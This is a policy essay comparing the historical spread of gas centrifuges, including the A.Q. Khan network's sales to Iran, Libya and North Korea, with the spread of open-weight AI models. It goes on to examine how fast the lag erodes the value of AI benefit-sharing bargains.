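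The countries also differed in ways that affect the comparison. Most of those that succeeded quickly on their own were rich and industrial, while Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan had less industry to draw on. China, India and Brazil succeeded without being rich, but all three had substantial scientific establishments. A study of countries that obtained centrifuges also leaves out any that gave up early without anyone noticing.

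Kemp is probably right that a state with competent engineers and a well-run research programme could build a basic centrifuge in a few years. His claim that this applies to nearly every state is weaker, because some governments can't organise such a programme. For them, a shortage of skilled people and equipment may still be a serious obstacle.

### The second, fifth and tenth states

The timeline below includes a state once it had a centrifuge of the reliable Soviet type that could enrich uranium, even if it had no plant. Enrichment by other methods doesn't count. The timeline therefore starts in 1953. Beams had separated uranium isotopes with centrifuges in 1941, but his machines broke down too often to be useful.

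| Place | Likely state | Year | Years after the first | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Soviet Union | 1953 | 0 | Soviet team perfected the design |
| Second | West Germany or the United States | 1959 or 1960 | 6 or 7 | A German company built its version in 1959, and Zippe finished his work in Virginia in 1960 |
| Fifth | Britain, France or Israel | 1961 or 1962 | 8 or 9 | Britain took 15 months from 1960, and the others would have finished in 1962 at the average pace |
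| Tenth | Sweden | about 1973 | about 20 | Sweden began in 1971, and the average programme took two years |

The dates for the fifth and tenth states are estimates. The fifth date depends on when the Dutch had a working machine, which is unclear. Kemp counts nine countries with successful programmes within about a decade of the American secrecy drive in 1960, which is consistent with a tenth succeeding in the early 1970s. If Sweden was slower than average, Italy or India could have been tenth by about 1974.

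A stricter count would include only states with a working centrifuge plant. The Soviet Union would still come first, in 1957. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had industrial plants in the 1970s, and Pakistan would probably be fifth. Kemp estimates in his chapter that by around 1983 Pakistan could produce enough material for one bomb every two years, which would be about 26 years after the first Soviet plant. China may have had a working plant before Pakistan. An informant told American intelligence in the 1970s that China had made weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges, but the Americans could not confirm the report. Too many later plants were secret to estimate reliably when the tenth state had one.

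## The A.Q. Khan network and its customers

Pakistan stole its centrifuge designs, made them work within a few years, and then supplied them to other states. It is the closest nuclear parallel to a fast follower (a developer that reproduces a capability soon after others have shown it) that also passes on what it copied. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan led the enrichment work and ran the sales. His customers' results are good evidence of how far a copied design can take a country that did not develop it.

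Laufer (2005) acknowledges in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that nobody knows the full extent of Khan's dealings. Iran and Libya are the best-documented cases because IAEA inspectors later questioned both governments and checked their answers against shipping papers, uranium traces and interviews with the sellers.

### From Amsterdam to Kahuta

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did contract work for the Dutch partner in Urenco. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that he was told to leave the centrifuge enrichment plant at Almelo after 17 days. But in 1974 he gained access to classified design documents, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

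India tested a nuclear device that year, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to come home and work for his country. Most accounts say he left in December 1975. The Acronym Institute, which dates his departure to 1976, says he took stolen designs and the names of 100 firms that could supply a centrifuge builder, and suggests the names may have mattered more. A drawing shows what a part should look like, but a country with little precision industry also needs to know who can make it. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) calls Khan a brilliant shopper and salesman but "not a great technologist".

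Khan became director of a secret enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, near Islamabad, in 1976. The standard account of the laboratory's purchases is *Nuclear Black Markets*, a dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). Its editor summarised it in a speech for the IAEA, *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007). Pakistan's agents paid up to 50 per cent above the market price and hid critical items in long lists of useless ones. When exporting countries tightened their controls in the late 1970s, the agents bought components instead of whole units, as well as unfinished parts, which the rules didn't always cover. Pakistan also built factories to make as much as it could at home.

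In a television interview reported in Aftergood (2009), *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan’s Nuclear Program*, Khan said that his laboratory first enriched uranium on 6 April 1978 and reached 90 per cent enrichment by early 1983. He also said that in December 1984 he told President Zia that Pakistan could detonate a weapon at a week's notice. Khan had an interest in making his laboratory look good, but the dates are plausible. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* shows that in January 1979 American intelligence expected a test with highly enriched uranium by 1983, or more likely 1984. Pakistan did not test a weapon until 1998.

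By Khan's dates, Pakistan needed about 28 months from his departure to its first enrichment and about seven years to reach bomb-grade uranium. Kemp found that the average programme took roughly as long as the first interval to get a basic machine ready for mass production. Pakistan had less industry than most of the countries Kemp studied and was copying more complicated machines, so the theft may still have saved it years.

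### From buyer to seller

Pakistan's first production model, the P-1, followed an early Urenco design. When Khan's laboratory began to replace it with the P-2, a faster machine with a rotor of very strong steel, he had spare P-1 centrifuges and parts. He also had suppliers who knew how to get such goods past customs officers. To sell to other countries, he had to do little more than redirect the same kinds of goods to them.

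Fitzpatrick describes the network as a loose set of suppliers and intermediaries, some of whom arranged deals without Khan. At least 30 foreign companies and middlemen did business with him. The Pakistani state authorised and paid for the original purchases, but by the time of the Libyan sales the business was almost entirely private. Fitzpatrick places the other dealings between these extremes and treats Khan as both an official and a businessman, with the balance varying by deal.

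Not everyone bought. In 1990 the network offered Iraq enrichment technology and designs for a bomb, but Iraq suspected a sting operation and declined.

### Iran's two decades

Iran started by searching the published literature in 1985, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). Two years later, three Iranian officials reportedly met a Sri Lankan businessman and a German engineer in Dubai. According to a document described in Arms Control Wonk (2005), the sellers offered a disassembled sample centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant, and materials for 2,000 machines. They also offered equipment for turning enriched uranium into metal and casting it, a step towards a bomb.

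Iran says it took much less. It told inspectors it received drawings and some components of two centrifuges in 1987 and did not pursue the casting equipment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) found Iran's account of the centrifuge purchase consistent with the other evidence.

For the next six years Iran assigned only three researchers to the project, by its own account, and did not ask the sellers for help with technical problems. In the mid-1990s it bought a second set of the same drawings and components for 500 P-1 machines. The components were so poor that in 1996 the network gave Iran drawings of the P-2 as compensation. Iran did nothing with the P-2 drawings until 2002 because, senior officials later said, it had not yet mastered centrifuge manufacturing.

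Iran also struggled with the simpler P-1. It told inspectors that it had trouble making the parts and that the machines it assembled were unreliable. Iran had an obvious reason to play down its progress, but the technical questions its staff asked the network during those years support its account.

In 1999, twelve years after the first drawings arrived, Iran fed uranium gas into a centrifuge for the first time. By 2002 it had tested up to 19 machines with nuclear material. It began building a pilot plant and a much larger one at Natanz in 2001, but suspended enrichment in late 2003 before it had operated a full cascade. It progressed much faster after resuming work in 2006. Iran tested its first complete cascade of 164 machines that April, and by 3 November 2007 it had 18 such cascades, or 2,952 machines, all supplied with uranium gas.

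That was 20 years after the first purchase, including a suspension of just over two years. Even then, the plant was processing less uranium than inspectors expected from its design. Iran said it had reached 4.8 per cent enrichment, but the highest level the IAEA had measured was 4.0 per cent. The expansion from one cascade to eighteen had taken only 19 months, so Iran spent most of the two decades learning to make and run the first reliable machines.

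Outside suppliers could still slow Iran down after it had the centrifuge drawings. In 2002 an Iranian company began work on a modified P-2 and found nearly all the materials in Iran, but not the bearings, oils and magnets. It obtained 150 magnets and tried to buy tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled the orders.

### Libya's unfinished plant

Libya bought far more from the network than Iran did but achieved far less with it. It first told the IAEA that its contacts with the network began in 1995. After some of the sellers contradicted this, Libya admitted that they had begun about a decade earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

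The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives the corrected history. In January 1984, Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who declined because he thought Libya lacked the people and industry to use it. Libya continued its own centrifuge project with a foreign expert, without success, until the expert left in 1992.

Libya changed its mind about Khan's offer in 1989. In January 1991 it received P-1 drawings and components but no complete machines, and it felt it had overpaid. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, which left much of the equipment Libya had ordered in storage in Dubai. The network later sold some of this equipment to Iran, and it made up most of what Iran received in the mid-1990s.

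In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for 200 more. It did not successfully test a single machine until October 2000. Its engineers then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. They had not completed any of the three by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya said none of its tests had used uranium.

In September 2000 the network delivered two P-2 centrifuges to Libya, which ordered 5,000 more and later raised the number to 10,000. The order included the pipes, pumps, drive systems and feeding equipment for a whole plant. The network's intermediaries bought or shipped the goods through thirteen countries, including Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and Switzerland. According to Fitzpatrick, Khan's people were also to assemble the machines, install them at a site outside Tripoli and run them. The whole programme reportedly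 cost Libya about $100 million.

P-2 centrifuge components began to arrive in Libya in large quantities in December 2002. When Libya gave up the programme a year later, it still had no rotors, which the centrifuges needed to enrich uranium, and the machine shop that might have been able to make them was still in crates.

Libya also lacked uranium in the right form. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger but could not turn it into the gas that centrifuges need. A conversion plant it had bought in 1986 never operated. It had discussed buying 20 tonnes of the gas from the network and received about 2. A Japanese government study of North Korea, cited in Nuclear Engineering International, assumed that 17 tonnes would yield 60 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. At that rate, Libya's 2 tonnes would have yielded about 7 kilograms, probably too little for a first bomb.

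The official who turned Khan down in 1984 was right that Libya had too few people who could build and run a plant. Nearly twenty years later, Libya could pay for a plant but still had too few of these people. The arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the Libyans "didn't seem very competent at this" and couldn't get the centrifuges they had bought to work, which is slightly unfair because they did get one to work.

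### North Korea

Much less is known about North Korea's purchases, because inspectors have never been able to reconstruct them. Nuclear Engineering International cites a New York Times report that Khan admitted negotiating with North Korea from the 1980s and making major shipments in the late 1990s. He reportedly supplied centrifuge designs, some uranium gas, a few assembled machines that North Korea could copy, and a shopping list for thousands more.

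In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that its engineers said held 2,000 working centrifuges, though the visitors could not confirm that the machines were running. If they were, North Korea took at most about fifteen years after the main shipments to get centrifuges working, and perhaps far less, since it may already have had a hidden plant. It was much better placed than Libya to use what it bought because it already had engineers who had run a reactor and separated plutonium.

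### The BBC China and the missing files

In October 2003 American agents arranged for the interception of the BBC China, a German ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. British and American officials were already negotiating with the Libyan government, and on 19 December Libya announced it was abandoning its weapons programme. By March 2004 the United States had removed the centrifuge equipment.

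Libya named Pakistan as the source. After denying for months that its technology had gone abroad, Pakistan confirmed that Khan had passed it to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. President Musharraf denied that the government had been involved, and the authorities confined Khan to his villa in Islamabad.

That same month, President Bush announced that the network was finished. Fitzpatrick was less sure in 2007. Only a few of the roughly 40 people publicly identified as Khan's associates were in prison. Investigators believed that the others had left the business but suspected that some associates had escaped notice.

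The information was harder to recover than the equipment. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive material was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. It covered centrifuges and, more disturbingly, nuclear weapon design. Some members also had documents on casting and machining highly enriched uranium, and these were more up to date than a related document found in Iran. Libya handed over its weapon drawings, which were stored under IAEA seal, but inspectors could not establish how many copies of the electronic files existed or who had them.

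### How much the designs helped

Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all worked from versions of the same European designs, with very different results.

| Country | First designs or parts | First uranium gas in a centrifuge | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | December 1975 | by April 1978 | about 2 years |
| Iran | 1987 | 1999 | about 12 years |
| Libya | January 1991 | none by December 2003 | nearly 13 years without success |
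| North Korea | late 1990s or earlier | unknown | unknown |

With the designs, buyers didn't have to invent a centrifuge or find out which materials could survive the spinning. The designs also came with evidence that the machine worked, so a team that failed knew the fault lay in its own parts or methods. But each country still had to make or buy thousands of accurate parts, balance the rotors, keep a cascade running and produce the uranium gas. Pakistan did these things quickly because it gave the project high priority and had a director who knew the European suppliers. Iran had the same kind of drawings but only three researchers for the first six years, so its slow start reflects low effort as well as the difficulty of the work.

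Purchases could also waste a buyer's time. Iran received duplicate drawings and bad components, and some goods Libya ordered went to Iran instead.

Fitzpatrick thinks the network made more difference than this record suggests. He argues that Khan "significantly lowered the technical barriers" by selling equipment freely and putting designs on computer disks. Fitzpatrick said in September 2007 that Libya might already have had a bomb if its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had not given up the programme. The network was also improving. It sold Iran drawings and samples in 1987, but by 2000 it was offering Libya a complete plant with people to run it. Libya stopped only a year after the large deliveries began, so its failure up to 2003 doesn't prove that the last and most ambitious purchase would have failed too.

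That objection is fair, but the timetable looks optimistic. Fitzpatrick suggests Libya could have gone from crates of incomplete centrifuges to a bomb in under four years, whereas Pakistan needed about seven years just to produce the uranium. Libya had taken more than three years to get one of its 20 assembled machines to work, and the IAEA concluded that Libya couldn't make the components of a weapon. It might have produced enriched uranium by 2007 if Khan's engineers had run the plant, but it would then have depended on them for every repair, which Fitzpatrick notes would have suited the network very well.

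The objection is stronger for Iran. The machines at Natanz were based on the ones Khan sold, and Iran had failed to buy enrichment technology openly before it turned to the black market. Without the network, Iran might have developed a simpler centrifuge about as quickly, or given up. The network probably let Iran enrich uranium sooner, but the evidence can't show how many years sooner.

### Iran's programme at the end of 2026

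By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to bomb grade. The 2015 nuclear deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, though its limits were due to expire in stages anyway.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, apart from one at Isfahan that inspectors have never visited, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. Heavy fighting eased in April, but talks on limiting the programme never got going. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

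The IAEA reported on 13 November that it still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or find out what had happened to another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have had no access to the bombed sites, and the IAEA doesn't know whether Iran is enriching uranium anywhere today. The strikes, which President Trump said in 2025 had "obliterated" the programme, wrecked the main plants, but Iran may still have the uranium, and any surviving engineers have the experience their predecessors lacked in 1987.

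## Comparing the spread of AI models with the spread of centrifuges

Iran took about twelve years to get from its first centrifuge drawings to a machine with uranium gas in it. Someone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and have it working the same day.

| Measure | Gas centrifuges | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first demonstration to an equivalent elsewhere | 6 or 7 years to the second state, about 20 to the tenth | about 4 to 8 months from a closed model's release to an open-weight equivalent |
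| Cost of a copy | perhaps $20 million for a small plant | almost nothing for the file, plus hardware to run it |
| Skill needed to use it | a team that can build, balance and run the machines | ordinary computing skill, and more for a serious attack |
| Physical bottleneck | accurate parts and uranium gas | chips and power, mainly for training and large-scale use |
| Visibility to inspectors | hidden plants are hard to find, but foreign purchases can reveal them | downloads leave little to find, but the largest data centres are conspicuous |
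| Can it be taken back? | equipment yes, knowledge no | downloaded weights no, access through a service yes |
| Does the dangerous threshold move? | hardly | it shifts with defences, and new dangerous abilities appear |

These times understate the difference. Centrifuges spread one state at a time, and each new owner had to run its own programme. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone with suitable hardware can get the model at once.

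### Why a model works on arrival

Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* divides the spread of a technology into four stages. New users gain access to it, put it to work and fit it into their existing systems, and then other states try to contain the effects. Khan's customers mostly got stuck at the second stage. Their drawings were incomplete and didn't explain why the designers had chosen a particular material or tolerance.

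With a model, the first two stages are almost the same step. DeepSeek's engineers needed a lot of unwritten skill to train R1, but the weights contain the result of that skill, and users can run them without understanding how they work. DeepSeek's paper on its training method is closer to a centrifuge drawing, and it is of little use to a country without a competent team. The weights are more like a finished centrifuge that its owner can copy for free.

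A centrifuge plant is expensive by comparison but cheap for a state. Milan quotes Kemp's 2014 estimate that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it. Libya reportedly spent about five times that without enriching any uranium, so the price of the equipment is a poor guide to what an inexperienced buyer will pay for a working plant.

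The third stage still takes time with AI. A hospital has to connect a model to its records, change how its staff work and satisfy its regulators. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker can skip these steps, so harmful uses may spread faster than beneficial ones. They add that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. A downloaded model, like a centrifuge drawing, does not provide all of these.

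### Chips, power and hidden plants

Anyone can copy a large open-weight model for free, but a country that wants to use it to serve millions of patients or schoolchildren needs large data centres and the electricity to run them. Suppliers can refuse to sell that country the chips, much as nuclear suppliers can refuse to sell enrichment equipment. Chip suppliers therefore have more control over large-scale benefits than over misuse, because a criminal may need to rent only enough computing power for a few successful attacks.

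Inspectors might find a very large AI data centre more easily than a secret centrifuge plant. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, calculate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a catering business. Older gaseous-diffusion plants used 10,000. A centrifuge plant can look like any other industrial building, and it leaks so little gas that instruments can't detect it from more than a few kilometres away.

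Buying parts abroad makes a secret programme easier to detect. Montgomery notes that Khan's customers all needed the same parts, which gave foreign intelligence agencies something to look for. The United States and Britain knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and they tracked the parts on the ship BBC China from the factory that made them. A government that buys tens of thousands of AI chips may leave a similar trail, but one that downloads a model and runs it on computers it already owns probably won't. Even training DeepSeek's V3 took only 2,048 chips, few enough to go unnoticed in a commercial data centre.

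### A fixed bomb and a moving frontier

According to Kemp, quoted by Nextgov, the requirements for a bomb have hardly changed. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, write that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. A state that reaches this fixed standard therefore has most of what it wanted, even if its rivals' weapons are far more advanced.

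In AI, a follower that reaches the leader's capability from a year ago gains the dangerous abilities that come with it, but the leader may already have new ones to withhold. A nuclear supplier had no such replacement. According to Wood and colleagues, producing the explosive material is the hardest step in building a bomb, so once another state could enrich uranium, the supplier had lost the most important thing it could withhold.

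Rules for AI are also harder to maintain because the frontier keeps moving. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. An agreement about AI would need frequent revision even if every party complied.

### Whether slow diffusion explains nuclear restraint

Slow spread of the technology does not fully explain why nuclear bargains lasted, so AI bargains need not fail just because AI spreads faster. If a lack of technology was all that restrained states, they would have built weapons roughly as they became able to, and they generally did not.

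American officials expected many countries to acquire nuclear weapons. In the 1960s President Kennedy thought fifteen to twenty-five nations might have them within a decade, according to the Cato Institute (2022). In a more cautious 1963 memo, the Defense Department predicted eight new nuclear powers, for a total of twelve (Knox and Squassoni, 2021), compared with nine today.

Meanwhile, West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Brazil all developed centrifuges, and none of them has built a bomb. Kemp told MIT News that most countries with the technology seem satisfied to have the ability in case they ever need it. If the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as he thinks, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted about forty years since the suppliers lost exclusive control.

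Kemp's explanation is that most states valued their economic and security ties with the United States and others more than a weapon they did not urgently need. A history republished by Bunk describes explicit trades of this kind, in which allies had to give up their nuclear ambitions to get protection from NATO or the Soviet Union. International condemnation of nuclear weapons also made them less attractive. The Defense Department had anticipated several of these reasons in its memo, including a lack of military need, legal restrictions and moral pressure.

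In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans agrees that few states want the bomb. He argues that it is useless for almost all military purposes and that leaders who pursue it increasingly look paranoid rather than prudent. But he disputes the common claim that more than forty states could build one within a few years. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* quotes an even stronger claim by Greenpeace, that 35 to 40 countries could do it in several months. Greenpeace attributed this to Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA.

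Hymans, updating the figures in his book *Achieving nuclear ambitions* (2012), counts seventeen projects in which a government committed to building a nuclear bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about seventeen years. If technology were the main obstacle, the later projects should have been quicker.

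He blames bad management. Most of the later attempts were in countries whose leaders could easily overrule their scientists and promote loyal staff over competent ones. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and produced no highly enriched uranium. China was also poor and politically chaotic, but it tested a bomb after nine years because the project's director, General Nie Rongzhen, protected his experts from political interference.

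Kemp and Hymans disagree less than they seem to. Kemp is writing about building a basic centrifuge, while Hymans counts complete weapons projects, and Kemp also thinks some governments can't run a research programme. Together they suggest that most states never wanted the bomb enough to build it, and that of the few that did, many lacked the competence. The states that lacked competence are some evidence that difficulty kept the number of nuclear powers down, though a supplier's secrecy had little to do with how well Iraq managed its scientists.

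Montgomery goes further and argues that Khan's activities slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler centrifuge in favour of the stolen design. Kemp estimates that the stolen design took six years to complete, while simple machines took two on average. Khan's later sales also exposed the buyers. The exposure is well documented, but the delay is less certain. Khan said his laboratory was enriching uranium after little more than two years, and many of the programmes in Kemp's average were in countries richer than Pakistan.

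The treaty itself may have caused much of the slowdown. Most observers give it a pivotal role, according to Knox and Squassoni. Hymans objects that its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. However, a treaty can restrain states without catching cheats. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, suspects that the treaty's members value the security it gives them and don't want an arms race with their neighbours. Each has less reason to build a bomb if it expects the others not to.

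So a bargain doesn't have to end when the suppliers lose exclusive control. The slow spread of the technology may still have helped, because it gave governments time to build the alliances and the treaty that later restrained states. The treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first atomic bombs and 15 years after the Soviet Union perfected its centrifuge. A leader in AI that can withhold a capability for eight months has far less time to negotiate.

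### Why restraint may be harder with AI

If alliances and a lack of demand explain most nuclear restraint, how fast AI spreads matters less than it seems to. A government could promise not to use AI to attack other countries' power grids and keep that promise even after a model capable of such attacks became freely available, because it valued what it got in return or feared retaliation.

States want AI for ordinary economic reasons. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in nearly every industry. Giving up capable AI would therefore make a country poorer in a way that giving up nuclear weapons does not.

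Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel to AI than the bomb is, because it also has a civilian use. States have been much less willing to give up enrichment than the bomb. Wood and colleagues estimate that even if enriching uranium at home cost three times the market price, it would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of nuclear electricity. Many governments would consider that a reasonable premium for independence. Several countries that renounced nuclear weapons went on building centrifuges. States may likewise agree not to use AI for certain purposes but refuse to give up the models that make those uses possible.

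Misuse of AI also requires no decision by a state. Hymans calls the idea that terrorists could build a bomb by themselves a fantasy, so a nuclear bargain mainly has to restrain governments. An American security guarantee gives a ransomware gang no reason to hold back. A government can make promises for its own agencies and prosecute criminals within its borders, but it can't guarantee that nobody will misuse a file anyone can download. The nuclear record therefore offers some hope for agreements about what states do with AI, but very little for preventing private misuse. The lag still determines how long defenders have to prepare for that misuse.

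### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model because AI is useful in many fields, has no essential input that suppliers can withhold, and becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. Only the lack of such an input directly affects how fast AI spreads. The breadth of its uses affects what a state would lose by giving it up, and the gradual rise in value affects how much a lead is worth.

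The closest thing to such an input is advanced chips, which only a few companies can design and make. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this control will last. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and they expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable ones. Better methods may also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They accept that export controls can give a country a window before its competitors catch up, but object to treating that window as permanent, so they would probably accept time-limited separability as well.

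They overstate the contrast between AI and nuclear technology. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while other states can't get the technology without its members. But if Kemp is right that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, the cartel has already lost much of its control, yet the treaty has survived.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about uranium, which they call a physical bottleneck with no equivalent in AI. They write that publicly available models are "at most a few months" behind the frontier, but they offer no measurement. Measured lags are somewhat longer, at four to eight months and perhaps ten on unfamiliar work. Their argument would still hold, since eight months is very short for a policy meant to deny access permanently. They also warn that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could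 defeat controls that had worked until then.

Some of their other objections would apply even if AI spread slowly. They expect that governments trying to enforce denial would move from chip controls to requiring licences for models and restricting the publication of weights, which would burden many innocent people. They would rather put that effort into making society more resilient. Their example is software that finds security flaws far faster than people can. It has been freely available for years, and defenders have used it to improve their own systems.

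Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such adjustments can be painful. They say that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that earlier government action might have reduced the damage. A few months' warning would be most useful in a period like that, if defenders used it to repair their systems.

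## When the thing offered loses its value

Many states kept their nuclear promises long after they could have built centrifuges, partly because they still valued what they received in return. Access to AI models, by contrast, becomes less valuable to the recipient as substitutes appear.

### What the proposals offer

Under *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe's 2024 plan, members would regulate their own frontier developers and share AI's benefits, especially with countries in the Global South. They would also prevent outsiders from undercutting either commitment. The sharing would compensate members for the burden of regulation. It could consist of cash, training, subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, or computing capacity reserved for running them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

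In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) survey ways to share the benefits of AI. A leading state could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or some of the money AI earns, and could make access conditional on safety rules. But they warn that sharing may be redundant if AI spreads quickly without it. Prices were already falling in early 2025, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times.

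Michel Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, treats sharing as a trade. The United States might give allies monitored access to models it doesn't sell, and in return the allies would work to stop weaponised AI from spreading. To protect its lead, the United States could offer models "1-3 generations behind" its best, offer narrower or slower models, or provide access through a service it could cut off at any time.

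All three proposals include benefits, such as cash, that have little to do with the lag. The problem is with access to models, which is also what distinguishes these plans from ordinary foreign aid.

### Why the reason to comply fades

The argument that such a bargain will weaken has four premises:

1. A recipient values an offered model by how much better it is than the free alternative, meaning the best capability it could have without joining the bargain.
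2. The free alternative catches up with any given model within the lag.
3. The restraint has to last much longer than the lag.
4. The main penalty for leaving is the loss of the offered model.

If all four are true, the penalty soon shrinks to nothing, while the restraint remains as much of a burden on the recipient as before. The recipient might still keep its promise, but no longer because of the benefit.

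A recipient can also buy closed models on general sale without joining the bargain. A rich government that can already buy GPT-6 Astra gains little from a promise of access except a discount and some assurance that nobody will cut it off.

### How long an offer keeps its value

In the earlier example, the frontier rises by 1.25 points a month and the best open-weight model trails it by a lag of L months. Suppose the leader hands over its best model once. After t months, that model is better than the free alternative by

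1.25 × (L − t) points.

The leader could instead make a rolling offer, replacing the model continually so that the recipient's is always a months behind the frontier. Its advantage is then

1.25 × (L − a) points,

which stays the same for as long as the lag does.

| Offer | With a four-month lag | With an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, handed over once | 5 points better at first, no better after 4 months | 10 points better at first, no better after 8 months |
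| Rolling offer, 2 months behind | always 2.5 points better | always 7.5 points better |
| Rolling offer, 6 months behind | always 2.5 points worse | always 2.5 points better |

Suppose the recipient would pay $1 million a month for each extra point, and restraint costs it $1 million a month for ten years, or $120 million in total. With a four-month lag, the model handed over once is worth only $10 million in total. The rolling offer two months behind is worth $300 million. A single transfer would therefore be a poor deal even for a recipient that intended to keep its word.

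The penalty for leaving depends on how the recipient gets the model. If the leader hands over the weights, the recipient can leave the next day and keep them, so leaving carries no penalty. If the leader provides the same model through a service, the recipient loses $5 million a month by leaving at the start, but less than $1 million a month after about three months, and from then on it does better outside the agreement.

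Real updates come at intervals. If the leader replaces the model every u months, the recipient's version is between a and a + u months behind. It stays ahead of the free alternative throughout only if

a + u < L.

If free models trail the leader's by four months, an offer that starts two months behind and gets an update every three months would be worthless for the last month of each cycle, because the free models would have caught up. The leader also has to keep each version below the danger level, and the earlier derivation showed that there may be no model that is both safe to hand over and better than the free ones.

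A single fast release can also remove most of the value of a rolling offer. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. On that day, a recipient whose model was always two months behind the frontier would have had almost no advantage.

### Models one to three generations old

Whether Justen's suggestion would work depends on how long a generation lasts. Epoch AI's table of models gives release dates and scores on its capabilities index, which we can use to estimate the offer's value on a particular day. On 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The next table counts each numbered release as a generation.

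| Releases behind | OpenAI model and age | Points above Kimi K2.6 | Anthropic Opus model and age | Points above Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-5.5, new | 6.6 | Opus 4.7, 1 week | 4.6 |
| 1 | GPT-5.4, 7 weeks | 4.5 | Opus 4.6, 11 weeks | 3.7 |
| 2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 11 weeks | 4.3 | Opus 4.5, 21 weeks | −1.7 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2, 19 weeks | 2.1 | Opus 4.1, 37 weeks | −6.9 |

OpenAI could have offered a model three releases old and still beaten the free alternative, while Anthropic could have gone back only one release because it had updated its Opus models less often. A company can also change how long a generation lasts by renumbering its products. An agreement should therefore specify the lag in months, or a margin over the best open-weight model, rather than a number of generations.

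Under a stricter reading of "generation", the offer is worthless. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. By then, GPT-4 was about 20 points below an open-weight Qwen model that Alibaba had published two weeks earlier.

These differences are uncertain because Kimi K2.6's score has a wide margin of error, and they may also be underestimates. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost half. If so, Opus 4.5 would still have been worth having for unfamiliar work, but Opus 4.1, at more than eight months old, probably would not.

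Justen adds that older American models could still be better than anything consumers can get if the United States closes off its frontier, so that companies stop selling their best systems. That would remove closed models from the free alternative but leave open-weight ones. His idea was also more promising when he wrote it. Near the end of 2024, the lag was close to ten months on one public index, so a six-month-old model would have kept a clear advantage.

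### Reliability, support and local integration

A government that wants to use AI in its hospitals needs someone to install the model, adapt it to local languages, fix security problems and provide support when it fails. If the leader provides these services, the offer may keep much of its value after an equivalent model becomes free.

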